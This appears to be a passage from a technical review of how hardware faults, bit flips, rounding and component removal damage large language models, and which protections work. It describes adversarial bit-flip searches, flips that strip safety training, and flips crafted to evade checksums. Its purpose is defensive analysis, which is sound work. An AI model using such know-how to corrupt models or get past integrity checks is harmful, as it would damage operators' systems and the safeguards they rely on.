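The studies also disagree about when a fault does most harm. Huang and colleagues find models more vulnerable while they process the prompt and produce the first token, and Xie and colleagues found the same for the prompt. Sun, Zhu and colleagues consider faults at this stage negligible, partly because it takes up little of the running time and so receives few faults. That reason is compatible with the other findings, but they also report that the model is highly resilient at this stage. Differences in the tasks or in how the studies count errors might explain the conflict.

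### Training on machines with real faults

All these experiments simulate faults. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, instead used 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they sometimes calculated wrongly. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data and order of operations, so any difference between the results came from a hardware error.

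The model resembled Llama 3 8B but had 16 blocks instead of 32. After each attention or feed-forward computation, the two machines compared their results, and the faulty machine then continued with the correct values. This stopped an error in one component from affecting the measurements of the next. Nine of the 15 machines made errors in the forward pass. The table shows the five that made the most:

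| Machine | Wrong attention results per million | Wrong feed-forward results per million | Worst relative error, attention | Worst relative error, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 28,900 | 2,250 | 318 | 976 |
| 10 | 4,780 | 1,030 | 1,120 | 262 |
| 1 | 15.5 | 0.51 | 99 | 312 |
| 9 | 11.0 | 0.51 | 119 | 200 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.12 | 43 | 89 |

The relative error is the average over the wrong values in one computation, so 318 means those values were off by an average of 318 times the correct value. The table gives the largest average at any point in training.

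Attention had more wrong results than the feed-forward component on all nine machines. Where both had errors, attention had about 5 to 160 times as many wrong results. Attention's errors were larger on five of these machines, and the feed-forward component's were larger on the other four. In the backward pass, attention had more wrong results on eight machines and the feed-forward component on four.

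These counts do not show that attention tolerates errors less well. Ma and colleagues counted wrong numbers at the end of each component, and one hardware error can produce many of them. A wrong key or value can alter the attention results of every later token, while a wrong number inside the feed-forward component alters the results of only one token. Attention could therefore have more wrong results even if the hardware failed equally often in both. In *TrainSDC*, Xia and colleagues instead simulated the same error in both components and compared the damage.

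The errors had little effect on most training runs. When Ma and colleagues let them affect a whole training step but corrected the weights afterwards, the error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of the gradients' size. When they stopped correcting the weights, the pre-training loss stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy machine, although the two machines' weights gradually diverged.

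Fine-tuning was riskier. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, and the model trained on the healthy machine scored 90.79%. Models trained on fourteen faulty machines scored within about one percentage point of that. On another faulty machine, machine 6, the loss jumped near the end of training and the finished model scored zero.

Machine 6 made very few errors in the component comparison, with fewer than two wrong attention results per billion. The comparison may have understated its faults, because pausing to exchange results reduces the load on the hardware. Machine 14, for example, rarely made errors during that test but made them at every step when the machines exchanged results less often. A low error count under light load is therefore weak evidence that a machine is safe to train on.

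## Rounding errors and removed components

Compression damages a model differently from a flipped bit. Rounding changes nearly every weight by a small amount, and some forms of pruning delete whole attention or feed-forward components. Attention does not seem especially fragile under either kind of damage. It appears to need no more bits than the feed-forward component, and several models lose almost no accuracy when a fifth or a quarter of their attention components are removed.

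### A small error in every weight

Rounding a whole model to four bits does little harm. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* reports a WikiText-2 perplexity of 8.87 in 16 bits, 9.04 in an eight-bit format, and 9.30 or 9.35 in four bits, depending on the method. A two-bit format raises it to 11.77. Four-bit rounding adds about 0.05 to the loss, roughly a hundredth of the increase from removing Llama-7B's super weight.

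The typical size of a rounding error depends on the step $\Delta$ between neighbouring stored values. Rounding can move a weight by anything up to half a step in either direction, and if all these errors are equally likely, their standard deviation is

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{12}}$$

An eight-bit matrix whose largest weight is 0.8 has a step of about 0.0063, so its rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 0.0018.

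Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested random noise of about this size in *Distance Is Not Enough*, which studies methods that make a model forget chosen material. As a control that moves the weights a long way without targeting anything, they added Gaussian noise to all of the roughly 10.2 billion feed-forward weights in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and left attention unchanged.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Total size of the change ($p=2$) | MMLU |
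|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.8% |
| 0.002 | 202 | 77.8% |
| 0.004 | 404 | 74.0% |

Doubling the noise made the drop in accuracy 4.8 times as large. The formula for average damage predicts a factor of four, but it applies to the loss rather than accuracy. Both accuracy results come from a single random seed.

A targeted change did more harm than the stronger noise, although the two were close in total size. Chen and colleagues' forgetting method sets 3% of the feed-forward weights to zero, choosing those that matter more for text on cyberattacks than for other text. The total change was 443, and MMLU fell to 66.8%. The noise test shows that feed-forward weights tolerate small random errors well, but finding out whether attention weights tolerate them better or worse would require adding the same noise to those weights.

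### Which matrices need more bits

The clustering study allows a rough comparison of components. It sorts a matrix's weights into groups of similar value and replaces every weight with its group's average. With 32 groups, a matrix of 58.7 million weights contains only 32 different numbers, so each weight can be stored in five bits. For each matrix, the researchers chose a number of groups that raised perplexity by at most 0.5. Most matrices needed 32 groups, and some needed 64, which takes six bits per weight.

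| Model | Feed-forward matrices with 64 groups | Attention matrices with 64 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 96 (19%) | 14 of 128 (11%) |
| A compressed Llama with about 3 billion weights | 29 of 84 (35%) | 21 of 112 (19%) |
| SmolLM2-135M | 23 of 90 (26%) | 27 of 120 (23%) |

Feed-forward matrices needed the extra bit slightly more often in all three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, a feed-forward matrix has 3.5 or 14 times as many weights as an attention matrix, depending on the attention projection. Errors in more weights add up to more damage, so a feed-forward matrix could need more bits even if each of its weights were less sensitive.

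The limit of 0.5 also separates the matrices only crudely. Clustering all 224 matrices in Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity by 0.44, from 8.64 to 9.08, so the increases from most individual matrices must have been far below the limit.

These counts do not distinguish the individual projections, but another experiment in the same study does. The researchers kept the groups of weights in one matrix of the 11th block but replaced the group averages with random numbers. In one version, they assigned the numbers to the groups in random order. In the other, they sorted the numbers first, so that the group with the largest weights still received the largest number. Perplexity was 9.08 before either change.

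| Projection | Weights | Random order | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 16.8 million | 9.83 | 9.48 |
| Key | 4.2 million | 9.77 | 9.48 |
| Value | 4.2 million | 10.02 | 9.14 |
| Output | 16.8 million | 10.42 | 9.18 |
| Gate | 58.7 million | 9.76 | 9.17 |
| Up | 58.7 million | 9.79 | 9.16 |
| Down | 58.7 million | 9.99 | 9.18 |

In the random-order version, the difference between the new gate projection matrix and the old one was 1.42 times the size of the old one. Two unrelated matrices of equal size differ by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times their size. The test therefore in effect replaced the gate projection with an unrelated matrix, yet perplexity rose by only 7%.

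The output projection did the most harm in this version, followed by the value and down projections. This fits the evidence from computed values that errors matter most in the two matrices that write directly to the residual stream. The value projection did as much damage as a down projection with 14 times as many weights, so it has a large influence for its size. But the gaps are small and could be partly due to chance. The paper also reports two different perplexities, 20.98 and 13.22, for the random-order test on the compressed Llama's gate projection.

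The sorted version is closer to a coarse rounding error, and it did the most harm in the query and key projections, probably because the sorted numbers were too small overall. In the gate projection, they reduced the typical weight to about 55% of its former size. The same reduction in a query projection would shrink all its attention scores to 55%, making the softmax spread attention more evenly. In a value, output or feed-forward matrix, it would mostly weaken one contribution to the residual stream.

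### Why gains usually stay unrounded

The clustering method leaves normalisation gains unchanged, as does the BitsAndBytes library. Storing the gains of Llama 3.1 8B in eight bits instead of 16 would save only a quarter of a megabyte of the model's 16 gigabytes.

Rounding the normalisation gains to eight bits could do real harm in some models. Gains can reach about 100 in models with standard attention. If a vector's largest gain is 100 and all its gains share one eight-bit step, the step is 0.79 and every gain below 0.39 becomes zero. A model with gains close to 1 would be much safer, because the step would be about 0.008. Sensitivity to such small errors can't be inferred from the damage caused by flipping an exponent bit, but it could be measured by rounding the gains alone.

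### Drift in scale

Weights can change a great deal without much harm if their overall scale stays the same. The clustering study shows this most clearly with a series of changes to the gate projection of the 11th block in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 9.08 |
| Halve every weight | 9.18 |
| Double every weight | 9.59 |
| Move the weights to random positions | 9.82 |
| Replace each weight by the square root of its size, keeping its sign | 1,160 |
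| The same, then restore the original mean and variance | 9.09 |

Taking square roots makes small weights much larger, so a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.1. The variance of the whole matrix rises 55-fold, which makes a typical weight about seven times as large. The weights in the last two rows are in the same order from smallest to largest, and rescaling them removed nearly all the damage.

Normalisation cancels a change of scale only if the change affects the whole vector it receives. An oversized gate projection enlarges the contribution of one feed-forward component, while the contributions of earlier blocks stay the same size. The next normalisation divides the whole vector by a larger number, which leaves too much of the faulty contribution and too little of the rest. Later blocks then receive a distorted input and add further errors.

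The effect is much stronger when many matrices change at once. The researchers replaced the group averages with sorted random numbers block by block, starting from the last block. Without correction, perplexity in all three models exceeded 100,000 times its starting value after two blocks. When they rescaled the random numbers to preserve each matrix's mean and variance, Llama 3.1 8B stayed within 1.6 times its starting perplexity with 56% of its blocks changed. The compressed Llama stayed within twice its starting perplexity with about half of its blocks changed. SmolLM2-135M reached five times its starting perplexity after a third of its blocks were changed and collapsed after two thirds.

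The collapse after two blocks is surprisingly abrupt, given that an uncorrected sorted replacement in one feed-forward matrix of Llama's 31st block raised perplexity only to 10.00. Either the errors of 14 matrices compound steeply, or the uncorrected numbers in the block-by-block test were much further off in scale. Preserving the scale clearly helps in both cases.

If every weight in a matrix drifts by the same amount, all the matrix's outputs shift equally. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and so removes this shift when it reaches the residual stream, but RMSNorm does not. The researchers trained small models that differed only in their normalisation, then added half a standard deviation to every weight in the attention and feed-forward matrices. Perplexity rose 263-fold with RMSNorm and did not change with LayerNorm.

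This gives some support to Chai and colleagues' idea that LayerNorm absorbs errors better, but only for errors that are the same in every coordinate. LayerNorm does not absorb even these errors when they enter inside a feed-forward component, because the activation function acts on them before any normalisation can remove them. Adding four standard deviations to one feed-forward input matrix multiplied perplexity by 1,206 in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, and by 8 in SmolLM2-135M, which uses RMSNorm.

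### Removing attention or feed-forward components

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, removed whole components from trained models. To choose them, they compared the residual stream before a component, $X$, with the stream after it, $Y$, and gave the component the score

$$S = 1 - \cos(X, Y)$$

A low score means the component barely changes the direction of the stream. The lowest-scoring components were removed, along with the normalisation in front of each, and the model was not retrained. The score follows *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025), which removed whole blocks and then briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the damage.

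The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of questions, including MMLU:

| Model | Intact | Without attention in 8 blocks | Without feed-forward in 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 blocks) | 70.3% | 69.8% | 53.4% |
| Llama-2-13B (40 blocks) | 68.2% | 68.1% | 61.9% |
| Llama-2-70B (80 blocks) | 73.9% | 73.7% | 72.5% |

Larger models could lose even more attention components. Llama-2-70B scored 73.8% without 32 of its 80 attention components and 71.5% without 40. Removing 32 feed-forward components instead reduced its score to 55.7%. When He and colleagues ranked both types in one list, the first 14 components removed from Mistral-7B and the first 18 from Llama-2-13B were all attention.

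*Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) supports the result for attention. Removing a third of Llama-2-13B's attention components lowered its average performance by 1.8% according to one version of the abstract and by 0.9% according to another. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, the journal version of their work, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that removing half of Llama-3-70B's attention components lowered its performance by 1.8%. They again found that removing feed-forward components was far more harmful, and link this to a loss of the model's ability to tell tokens apart.

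The difference between removing attention and feed-forward components is smaller on MMLU, the test that most fault searches use. Llama-2-13B scored 55.1% on it when intact and 54.5% after losing either eight attention components or eight feed-forward components. Removing feed-forward components did more damage on other tasks, such as a set of yes-or-no questions on which accuracy fell from 80.7% to 63.4%. Mistral-7B's MMLU scores did differ, at 62.2% with attention components removed and 53.3% with feed-forward components removed.

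Removing the same number of components also removes far more feed-forward weights than attention weights. In Mistral-7B, which has the same dimensions per block as Llama 3.1 8B, one feed-forward component has as many weights as 4.2 attention components. Some of the tests by He and colleagues happen to remove similar numbers of weights:

| Model | Removed | Weights removed | Fall in average accuracy |
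|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 attention | 0.50 billion | 3.0 points |
| Mistral-7B | 4 feed-forward | 0.70 billion | 3.4 points |
| Llama-2-13B | 16 attention | 1.68 billion | 2.1 points |
| Llama-2-13B | 8 feed-forward | 1.70 billion | 6.3 points |
| Llama-2-70B | 40 attention | 6.04 billion | 2.4 points |
| Llama-2-70B | 8 feed-forward | 5.64 billion | 1.4 points |

Per weight removed, losing attention is clearly less damaging than losing feed-forward layers only in Llama-2-13B. The damage is about equal in Mistral-7B, and losing attention is more damaging in Llama-2-70B. The claim that attention is more dispensable therefore holds for whole components but not consistently for equal numbers of weights.

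Not every attention component can be removed, either. Llama-3-8B, which has the same dimensions as the model used in most of the fault searches, still scored 65.1% on MMLU with eight of its 32 attention components removed and 63.9% with 12 removed. Its score fell to 38.2% with 16 removed and to 23.0%, slightly below chance, with 20 removed.

### Why a removable component can still do harm

In the removal tests, He and colleagues removed the components that seemed to matter least, whereas fault searches look for the few weights that matter most. A model can work almost as well without 12 of its 32 attention components and still fail if it loses a few certain weights in the other 20.

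Even a fault inside a removable component can be worse than removing it. If the component normally adds a vector $a$ to the residual stream and a fault changes this to $\tilde{a}$, the errors in the stream are

$$\text{removal: } -a, \qquad\qquad \text{corruption: } \tilde{a} - a$$

Removing a component never causes an error larger than its normal contribution, but corrupting it can cause a much larger error. Suppose the stream is $x = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ and attention adds $a = (0.1, 0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$. The table shows the stream after the addition and after RMSNorm, with all gains equal to 1.

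| What attention adds | Size of the error | Stream | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct vector | 0 | (1.1, −0.9, 0.9, −1.1) | (1.09, −0.90, 0.90, −1.09) |
| Nothing | 0.2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| An unrelated vector of the same size, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.28 | (1.1, −0.9, 1.1, −0.9) | (1.09, −0.90, 1.09, −0.90) |
| The correct vector with 100 added to the first coordinate | 100 | (101.1, −0.9, 0.9, −1.1) | (2.00, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02) |

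Removing attention still leaves the later blocks with nearly the right vector. Replacing its output with an unrelated vector of normal size is only slightly worse than removing it. In the last row, one huge value erases what the earlier blocks put into the other three coordinates, even though removing attention entirely would have done little harm.

The same example shows why such a component looks redundant. If $a$ is at right angles to the stream and $r$ times as long, its score is

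$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

which is only 0.005 when $r$ is 0.1, as it is here. In the 2026 paper, He and colleagues name the small size of attention's outputs as one of three causes of its redundancy, with sparse attention patterns and token vectors that have become too similar. Small outputs make removal cheap, but they do not limit how large an output can become when a weight is wrong.

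The amount of damage depends on the fault. The softmax limits the effect of query and key errors, and the clustering study's results are consistent with this. None of its changes to a query projection raised perplexity by more than about 30%, apparently in SmolLM2-135M. In that model, shuffling the group averages in a gate projection raised perplexity from 28 to 3,151. The softmax does not limit errors in the value and output projections, so those are the attention weights through which a removable component could do serious damage.

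Removal is not always the milder error. Taking out Llama-7B's super weight adds nothing wrong to the stream, yet it ruins the model.

One could test how far this explanation holds by replacing the outputs of attention components that a model can do without with random vectors of increasing size. If accuracy stayed high until the vectors were much larger than the components' normal outputs, the danger would come from the size of the fault rather than from anything special about attention.

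### Early, middle and late blocks

In the clustering study, depth mattered much more than the type of projection. The researchers repeated the two random replacements on one feed-forward matrix, apparently always the gate projection, in an early, a middle and a late block. The paper numbers blocks from zero, so its "layer 1" is the second block.

| Model and block | Before | Random order | Sorted |
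|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, block 2 of 32 | 9.08 | 2,260 | 11.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, block 11 | 9.08 | 9.76 | 9.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, block 31 | 9.08 | 47.3 | 10.00 |
| SmolLM2-135M, block 2 of 30 | 27.52 | 42.6 | 28.5 |
| SmolLM2-135M, block 11 | 27.52 | 43.9 | 28.4 |
| SmolLM2-135M, block 29 | 27.52 | 70.0 | 39.4 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the random-order replacement raised the loss by 5.5 in block 2, 0.07 in block 11 and 1.65 in block 31. The same test on all seven projections of block 11 gave rises between 0.07 and 0.14. The effect therefore varied up to 76-fold between blocks, but at most twofold between projections within block 11. If attention and feed-forward weights are compared at different depths, any difference between them could easily be due to depth.

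The researchers attribute the sensitivity of early blocks to their position, since an error near the start passes through more blocks and so has more chances to grow. Position cannot be the whole explanation, because in both models the late block was more sensitive than the middle one, and block 2 of SmolLM2-135M was no more sensitive than block 11.

Block 2 of Llama 3.1 8B may be sensitive because it contains the down projection where Guo and colleagues found many of the model's critical bits. The gate projection helps compute the values that the down projection multiplies. If the model's massive activations also begin in the second block and end in the 31st, as in Llama 2 7B, the early and late tests were on the two blocks where a wrong feed-forward output matters most.

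Another test on SmolLM2-135M suggests that fragility depends more on a few special blocks than on a gradual trend with depth. The researchers added the same constant to the weights of one block at a time and compared the model's final activations with those of the undamaged model. The cosine similarity was 0.78 for the first block and above 0.99 for every later one. If errors grew with each block they passed through, the similarity should have risen gradually. The differences were much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where the lowest similarity was 0.94.

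The paper also overstates how regular its depth results are when it claims that, at every depth tested, changes that scramble the order of the weights do more harm than changes that preserve it. In block 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, one change that scrambled the order but kept the signs raised perplexity only to 9.64, while a shift that preserved the order but changed some signs raised it to 117.

In the removal studies, the first and last blocks of a model matter more than most of the blocks between them. He and colleagues found the lowest scores in deep blocks other than the last ones, and their method removed components from those blocks first. In MAP-Neo-7B, a model with published training checkpoints, the first block's scores were far higher than those of the other blocks. The cosine score may exaggerate this pattern, because one very large coordinate can keep $X$ and $Y$ pointing in almost the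 same direction while the other coordinates change. If that coordinate accounts for 90% of the length of both vectors, the score cannot exceed 0.38, and it is only 0.19 when the remaining coordinates of $Y$ are unrelated to those of $X$. These massive activations typically last from an early block to a late one, and the low scores occur in the same range.

Position alone did not predict sensitivity in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' small translation model either. Repeating the random replacement on every block of Llama 3.1 8B would show whether position or the massive activations explain the sensitivity. If position is the cause, blocks 3 and 4 should be nearly as sensitive as block 2, whereas if the massive activations are, sensitivity should drop sharply after block 2 and rise again only near block 31.

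## Where to put protection and checks

Protecting a model's weights takes memory or running time, so an operator may want to protect only the weights whose corruption does the most harm. Khalil and Hoque recommend concentrating error-correcting memory, parity bits or redundant copies on normalisation and attention, where their search found most of its critical bits. This is safe only if the model can tolerate faults in the unprotected weights, which are mostly feed-forward weights.

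### Error correction at the chosen bits

Khalil and Hoque tested protection with SECDED, the common form of error-correcting memory, which corrects one flipped bit per memory word. When SECDED protected the locations their search had chosen, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.8% on MMLU after the attack, 0.1 points below its intact score. DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-2 Large also lost 0.1 points each.

This is weak evidence about where protection belongs. The chosen bits lie in different memory words, so each affected word has exactly one flipped bit, which the code always corrects. The code would have restored any five isolated bits in any component. A fully corrected model is identical to the intact one, so the 0.1 points missing in all three models must have another cause, such as variation between test runs.

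A stronger test would lock all the attention and normalisation weights and run the search again on the rest. Khalil and Hoque do not report such a test. Their scheme would probably fail it on Llama 3.1 8B, because Guo and colleagues ruined that model with single flips in the down projection of its second block, which the scheme does not protect.

### Three rounds of protection on Mistral-7B

In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched Mistral-7B three times for weights where flips would break the model. They protected nothing during the first search, and before each later one they protected all the weights found so far. Breaking the model took more flips each time, but every search succeeded.

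Some increase was to be expected, because a search that tries the most promising weights first has to start further down its list once those weights are protected. The experiment therefore shows only that this search needed more flips after protection. A search that ranks weights differently might need fewer, by flipping weights that this one never considered. Three rounds on one model are also too few to show whether the number of flips would keep rising. Protecting a short list of weights would be a real defence if that number rose into the thousands, but would only delay an attacker if it levelled off at a few dozen.

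When Guo and colleagues excluded the entire down projection that held many of the critical bits in Llama 3.1 8B, the number of flips needed to ruin the model did not rise, because single flips elsewhere were still enough.

### What it costs to copy each component

The table shows the memory needed to protect each component of Llama 3.1 8B, with weights stored at 16 bits each. The last column assumes the usual eight check bits for every 64 bits of data.

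| Component | One extra copy | SECDED check bits |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation gains | 0.53 MB | 0.07 MB |
| Attention | 2.7 GB | 0.34 GB |
| Feed-forward | 11.3 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Embedding and output matrix | 2.1 GB | 0.26 GB |

An extra copy of all the gains adds half a megabyte to a 16-gigabyte model, so an operator can protect the gains without first determining how fragile they are. If two copies differ, the operator can't tell from the copies alone which one is wrong. The operator therefore also needs either a checksum for each copy or a third copy for a majority vote, which brings the added storage to about 1.1 MB.

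In eight-bit models, the step sizes that convert stored integers back into weights are another small set of numbers that deserves the same treatment. With a 32-bit step size for each row of each attention and feed-forward matrix, Llama 3.1 8B would have about 1.4 million of them, or 5.5 MB. An error in one would rescale all 4,096 or 14,336 weights in its row. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites work in which attacks on step sizes bypassed existing protection for critical bits.

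Leaving the feed-forward component unprotected saves far more, about 70% of the overhead of protecting the whole model, but it is also much riskier, because a single bit flip in an unprotected matrix can ruin the model.

One compromise would be to protect only the feed-forward matrices known to be dangerous. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are mainly the down projections of the first two blocks, and copying both takes 235 MB. However, the dangerous matrices differ between models. Liu and Chen verified one single-bit failure in each of three eight-bit models:

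| Model | Matrix | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity after one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Value projection, second block | 5.18 | 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gate projection, second block | 6.13 | 428,000 |
| OPT-125M | First feed-forward matrix, third block | 25.17 | 2,480 |

Protecting only down projections would have missed all three of these bits. Protecting only attention and normalisation would have missed two.

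### Accidents and informed attackers

Whether selective protection is worthwhile depends on who or what causes the faults. Let $S$ be the set of protected bits, $q$ the chance that any given bit flips by accident and $h_i$ the harm if bit $i$ flips. If accidental flips are rare enough to occur one at a time, the expected harm is

$$q\sum_{i \notin S} h_i$$

An attacker faces a different quantity, the smallest number of flips that still works:

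$$\min\{\,|F| : F \cap S = \varnothing \text{ and flipping } F \text{ ruins the model}\,\}$$

Under accidental faults, each protected bit lowers the total risk by a fixed amount, so protecting three of four equally dangerous bits removes three quarters of the risk. An attacker who knows which bits are protected will target the fourth, so protecting the other three doesn't prevent the attack. Keeping the list of protected bits secret helps little for a public model, because the attacker can run the same search for dangerous bits on another copy.

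The best components to protect can differ between the two cases. In the 16-bit Qwen2.5-7B, almost every random flip of a top exponent bit may ruin the model, wherever it occurs. If the same held for Llama 3.1 8B, protecting the feed-forward component would remove 70% of the accidental risk, compared with only about 17% for protecting attention and normalisation.

To detect accidental faults in 16-bit models, an operator could instead scan regularly for weights outside the usual range of −2 to 2. This would find most flips of the top exponent bit without a stored copy of the weights, but the operator would need a short list of the weights that are supposed to be large. The scan would not work in an eight-bit matrix, where a flipped weight normally stays within the usual range.

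### Checks on the whole model

An operator who checks every weight does not need to know which ones are critical. Liu and Chen tested one such method, RADAR, which divides the weights into groups and stores a short checksum for each group. With 512 weights per group and two bits per checksum, the checksums added 0.05% to the storage.

The checks slowed the model much more when it was generating text than when it was processing a prompt. While a model processes a prompt, it can read its weights once for thousands of tokens, and the checksums added less than 5% to the time. While it generates text, it reads all its weights again for every new token. Checking them each time roughly doubles the memory traffic, and it more than doubled the time per token in the two largest of four models. An operator could check once every thousand tokens and reduce the added time to about a thousandth, but the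 tokens generated since the last check would be unverified.

Short checksums also give little protection against an informed attacker. Liu and Chen reproduced all three of their single-bit failures by adding a second flip that left the group's checksum unchanged. A long cryptographic hash would make such changes impractical to find, as long as the attacker could not also replace the stored hash.

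RADAR sets every damaged group it finds to zero, which can do more harm than the errors themselves. In one test, Liu and Chen flipped each bit with a probability of 0.03%, which puts at least one wrong bit in about 71% of groups. The rest of the model could not compensate for losing so many groups, and all 1,000 trials failed in each of four models. Without RADAR, most of the same trials caused no serious harm. A checksum is more useful if it triggers a reload from a clean copy.

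Error-correcting memory for the whole model avoids the search for critical weights and the reload. It needs about 2 GB of check bits for Llama 3.1 8B and corrects any isolated flip, including one in a gain, an embedding or a step size. It does not correct several flips in one word, or calculation errors that occur after the processor has read the right weight. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that got past error-correcting memory, and a field study in which SECDED could not handle a substantial share of real memory faults.

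### A fixed test input

Tahmasivand and colleagues detect a changed weight from the model's output. They run a fixed test text through the intact model and store a record of its final output, just before the model picks a token. Later they run the same text again and compare the result with the record. The comparison is exact, so even a difference too small to change the chosen token counts as a fault.

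They injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models. A longer test text exposed more of the flips but took longer to run, as these results for Llama 3.1 8B in BF16 show:

| Length of test text, in tokens | Flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 89.6% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 17.0% |

The running times assume one test after every answer of up to 200 tokens. The undetected bit flips were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight and did not noticeably change perplexity. At a length of 200 tokens, the detection rate ranged from 91.1% to 99.8% across the ten models, so the rate of more than 94% claimed in the paper's abstract does not hold for all of them at this length.

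The coverage figures also seem to leave out most of the embedding matrix. A model reads only the embedding rows of the tokens in its input, so with a 1,000-token text, Llama 3.1 8B reads at most 1,000 of its 128,256 rows. That matrix has 6.5% of the model's weights. If the injected flips had been spread evenly over all weights, the test could have detected at most about 93.5% of them, yet the reported figure is 98.1%. An operator would need a separate checksum for the embedding matrix. The same problem arises in a mixture-of-experts model if the test text never activates some of the experts.

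Exact comparison can detect attacks that watching a model's accuracy might miss, because some attacks leave the model fluent and change only its behaviour on selected requests. Tahmasivand and colleagues tested one model against two attacks that remove safety training, using 5 to 25 flips each, and detected every case. They did not test whether an attacker who knows the test text could find flips that leave its output unchanged. Random or frequently changed test texts would make such flips harder to find.

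The test can miss a brief error during a calculation, which may spoil the user's answer and be gone before the test begins. The comparison can also raise false alarms if the undamaged model does not give identical numbers every time, which can happen when an operator changes the batch size or updates the software.

Tahmasivand and colleagues repair damaged weights using extra stored data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. For Llama 3.1 8B in 16 bits, that would be 0.3 to 0.8 GB. They compare each layer's output with a stored reference, narrow the error down to particular rows and columns, and solve linear equations for the original values. The method can restore up to 50 weights per layer, and they report that it is over 100 times as fast as reloading the model.

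### Finding and repairing a damaged block

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) looks for the damaged block, with or without a clean copy of the model. With a clean copy, it runs the same input through both models and compares their residual streams block by block. The first block where the streams differ by more than ordinary numerical noise is the damaged one. *BitFlipScope* then compares the outputs of that block's attention and feed-forward components, and finally the weights of the component that differs.

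Without a clean copy, they change how much each block adds to the stream. If $h_i$ is the stream before block $i$ and $F_i(h_i)$ is what the block adds, they compute

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha\,F_i(h_i)$$

for eight values of $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.4, one block at a time, and measure the loss on questions with known answers. Turning down a damaged block lowers the loss and turning it up raises the loss sharply. In an intact block, the same changes have little effect. For a model with 32 blocks this takes 256 runs over the questions, and 64 questions were enough to identify the right block.

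Karamat and colleagues injected faults into four blocks of Llama 3.2 3B and four of Llama 3.1 8B, and found the damaged block each time. Using a clean copy, they also located faults in the up and down projections and in the query, key and value projections. Replacing the damaged weights restored the original accuracy. They do not report tests on gains, gate projections or attention output projections.

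Without a clean copy, they repaired the model by removing the damaged block's contribution altogether:

| Model | MMLU, intact | After one flip | After removing the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

Losing a block's normal contribution did less harm than the fault, as with removable attention components. Removal should work much less well in the blocks where faults do the most harm. In the sensitive second block of Llama 3.1 8B, removal would probably also eliminate the massive activations that later blocks depend on, much as removing a super weight does. The four blocks tested in this model did not include the second one, whether numbering starts at zero or one.

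The most sensitive place is therefore a good place for a spare copy but may be a poor place for a repair that removes something. A repair can also be made after the fault, because a huge wrong value in a Llama model's residual stream leaves the other coordinates intact. If software limited the wrong value after the block had added it to the stream, later blocks could use the stream again. The limit would have to differ between coordinates, because a single limit for all of them would also clip the model's own massive activations.

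*FT2* showed in clipping tests that range limits work for errors in computed values. These limits cannot detect a wrong weight whose effects stay within the normal range, so they complement a check on the stored weights.

### Spreading out large activations

Liu and Chen try to make individual weights less critical in the first place. In all three single-bit failures they verified, the damaged weight multiplied one of the two largest coordinates of its matrix's input. Their method, Rotated Robustness, spreads such coordinates over many others before the multiplication. If $X$ is the input and $W$ the matrix, they choose a rotation $Q$ and use the identity

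$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W)$$

The model stores $Q^{\top}W$ in place of $W$ and rotates its activations as it runs, which leaves the result unchanged apart from rounding. When the rotation spreads one large value evenly over 4,096 coordinates, it adds 1/64 of that value's size to each, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. A value of 500 then contributes about 7.8 to each coordinate, so a flip that changes a weight by 0.8 causes an error of about 6 from that value instead of 400.

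To save time, Liu and Chen mix the largest coordinates more thoroughly than the others. They tested eight models by searching for the most damaging flips in the rotated weights. Without protection, every model's perplexity passed 100 within 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, six of the eight stayed below 100 after 100 flips, and the other two passed it after 79 and 99 flips. The search had access to the gradients of the rotated model's loss but not to the rotation itself.

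A control experiment links the improvement to the large activations. Liu and Chen kept the same amount of mixing but assigned it to coordinates at random, so some of those with the largest activations received little. After 100 flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 181,000 with random assignment and 5.31 with proper assignment. Proper assignment also did better in the other 11 comparisons. This strongly supports the idea that corrupting a matrix weight is dangerous mainly because of the activation it multiplies.

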